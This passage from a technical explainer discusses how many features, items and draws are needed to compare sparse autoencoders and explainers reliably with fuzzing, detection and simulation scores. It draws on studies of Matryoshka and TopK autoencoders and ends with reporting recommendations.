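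Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, used fuzzing for a comparison of this kind. They trained Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest smaller autoencoders inside larger ones. The first 16,000 features have to reconstruct the language model's internal numbers on their own, and so do the first 32,000 and the full 65,000. They compared these with an ordinary TopK autoencoder, which keeps only the strongest activations on each token and can later be cut down to its most important features if a user wants a smaller version.

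The Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed the model's activations better than the TopK autoencoders when the researchers used only part of the feature list. However, the Matryoshka autoencoders scored slightly worse on fuzzing, tested with 400 randomly selected features of Gemma 2 2B. Their first features scored above average, but scores soon fell for features later in the list. Simulation scores followed a similar pattern, with a mean correlation of 0.74 for the innermost features and 0.57 for the full set. Peter and Søgaard concluded that the TopK autoencoders were more interpretable.

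Whether 400 features are enough depends on the size of the difference. If a feature's true score varies with variance $\sigma_f^2$, and the limited number of items adds an error variance of $\sigma_e^2$, the average over $F$ features has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_f^2 + \sigma_e^2}{F}}$$

The spread of scores reported by Paulo and colleagues implies a true variance of about 0.019. Assuming that value, an average score of 0.76 and independent items, the designs below can detect these differences between two autoencoders:

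| Features per autoencoder | Items per feature | Total items | Smallest difference outside the 95 per cent range of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.027 |
| 400 | 200 | 80,000 | 0.020 |
| 8,000 | 10 | 80,000 | 0.006 |

Testing more features makes the average score much more repeatable than adding items for the same features does. Ten items are far too few to judge any one feature, but the errors largely cancel out when scores are averaged across many features. At the price given by Paulo and colleagues, 7,600 more explanations would cost about $1.50 per autoencoder, before scoring.

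Peter and Søgaard used 10 test samples per feature for simulation. If they did the same for fuzzing and tested 400 features per autoencoder, a difference described as slight could easily be under 0.027, which is small enough to be due to chance. The evidence for the drop after the first features is even weaker, because with ten groups of 40 features, two groups would have to differ by about 0.085 for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

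It is also unclear how they grouped the features. According to the text, they used activation frequency, but the figure's caption refers to the features' positions in the autoencoder. A feature's position shows which nested part it belongs to in a Matryoshka autoencoder, but has no particular meaning in an ordinary one.

Testing more features can't correct a systematic difference in the test items. If one autoencoder's features are active on more tokens, its correctly marked items have more marks, and the scorer has more opportunities to reject them. A fair comparison therefore matches the features by how often they activate and how many marks they produce, and it uses the same corpus, explainer, scorer and method for creating wrong marks. Two or three complete runs with new examples are enough to see whether the ranking holds. The results should include the share of features that were too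 rare to test, because leaving out many difficult features can raise an autoencoder's average.

### Comparing explainers

Explainers are easier to compare because they can explain the same features. A researcher can score two explainers' explanations of each feature on the same items, then average the differences across features. This removes most of the variation caused by some features being easier than others.

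Suppose two explainers are scored on the same 100 features, each explainer's scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 across features, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. The differences between the explainers' scores then have a standard deviation of 0.14 × √(2 × 0.2), or about 0.09, and their average has a standard error of about 0.009. If the explainers were scored on different features, each would need about 500 features to reach the same precision.

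Paulo and colleagues compared three language models and human-written explanations:

| Explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Human | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.36 |

Human explanations scored no better than those of the two larger models on fuzzing, but clearly higher on simulation. The simulation scores and the human explanations cover only 100 features. People may have described more precisely which tokens in a passage activate the feature, but that precision wouldn't raise their scores on a test whose wrong marks are easy to spot. A tie on fuzzing therefore doesn't show that two explainers are equally good. Adding wrong marks close to the right ones, as with the web address, would make the test more sensitive to such differences.

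The two explainers should see the same activating contexts, unless the purpose is to compare ways of choosing contexts. The test contexts should come from all ten deciles. Fifty or more items of each kind per feature are useful if the researcher also wants to read the cases where the explainers disagree. If the researcher only wants the average, it is better to use fewer items per feature and more features.

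One set of contexts per feature is enough if there are several hundred features, because each feature's contexts are drawn at random separately. Running one explainer twice with different contexts also helps. If its two runs differ by 0.02 on average, a gap of 0.02 between two explainers isn't evidence that one is better. The report should include the average paired difference and its standard error, as well as the two medians. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether the paired design made a small difference detectable.

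### Picking single features

Choosing individual features is the most demanding use of the score, because errors no longer average out across features. A researcher might want to pick the ten most interpretable features to study by hand, or to decide whether one explanation is good enough to rely on.

With the same assumed variance of 0.019, the number of items limits the ICC as follows:

| Correctly marked items | Wrongly marked items | Highest expected ICC |
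|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.95 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.62 |

These are best cases, calculated for independent items and a fixed explanation. They also depend on true scores varying widely between features. If the true scores had a standard deviation of only 0.03, even 100 items of each kind would give an ICC of about 0.5.

Selecting the highest scores also selects for lucky errors. A rough estimate of a feature's true score moves its measured score towards the average in proportion to the ICC:

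$$\text{estimated score} = \text{average} + \text{ICC} \times (\text{measured score} - \text{average})$$

If the average score is 0.76, a feature that scored 0.95 on 20 correct and 5 wrong items has an estimated true score of 0.88 (0.76 + 0.62 × 0.19). With 100 items of each kind, the estimate is 0.94. Rescoring the selected features on new items removes most of the upward bias from selecting high-scoring features.

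*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* also compared the ten highest-scoring features under different conditions. It divided the overlap between two top-ten lists by the overlap expected from random lists, a ratio it calls lift. Random lists of ten from about 250 features seldom share even one, so a modest overlap can produce a high lift. On Pythia, fuzzing had a lift of 9.25 under paraphrase, which corresponds to about three shared features out of ten. Detection had a lift of 42.87, which corresponds to about nine.

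When the explainer changed, the fuzzing lists shared about three of their ten features and the detection lists about one. Across draws, the fuzzing lists shared about two and the detection lists about one. Detection is therefore not always the safer choice for picking features, despite its higher ICC when the explainer changes. But with either score, a list that keeps so few of its ten features is a poor basis for selecting them.

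Averaging several draws improves the ranking. If one draw has an ICC of $r$, the average of $K$ independent draws has

$$\text{ICC}_K = \frac{K r}{1 + (K-1)r}$$

On Pythia, five draws would raise the ICC of the study's fuzzing test from 0.349 to 0.73. On Apertus, five draws would raise it from 0.162 to only 0.49, and reaching 0.75 would take 16 draws. Because the ICC on Apertus starts so low, it makes more sense to improve the items before adding draws.

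To decide whether an existing explanation is reliable, the researcher should keep its wording and draw new test items. To claim that a feature is interpretable, the researcher should also draw new examples for the explainer and write new explanations, preferably with a second explainer. The researcher should score each new explanation, because explanations with similar wording can score differently. In one Pythia example, five draws gave almost identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while their fuzzing scores stayed between 0.55 and 0.60.

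To score single features, a researcher can reasonably start with a small test that discards the weakest explanations. The researcher then tests each remaining feature with at least 100 items of each kind and three to five draws, and computes a final score on items not used in the selection. The report should give each feature's score on every draw, its acceptance and rejection rates, and how many features it was selected from.

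*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* proposes a minimum reporting checklist: the corpus, the number and choice of activating examples, the number of draws, the explainer, and at least one measure of stability. A fuzzing report also needs to include the scorer, the number and placement of the wrong marks, and the exact statistic. Without those details, another researcher can't rebuild the test items or tell whether a different score comes from the features or from the test.
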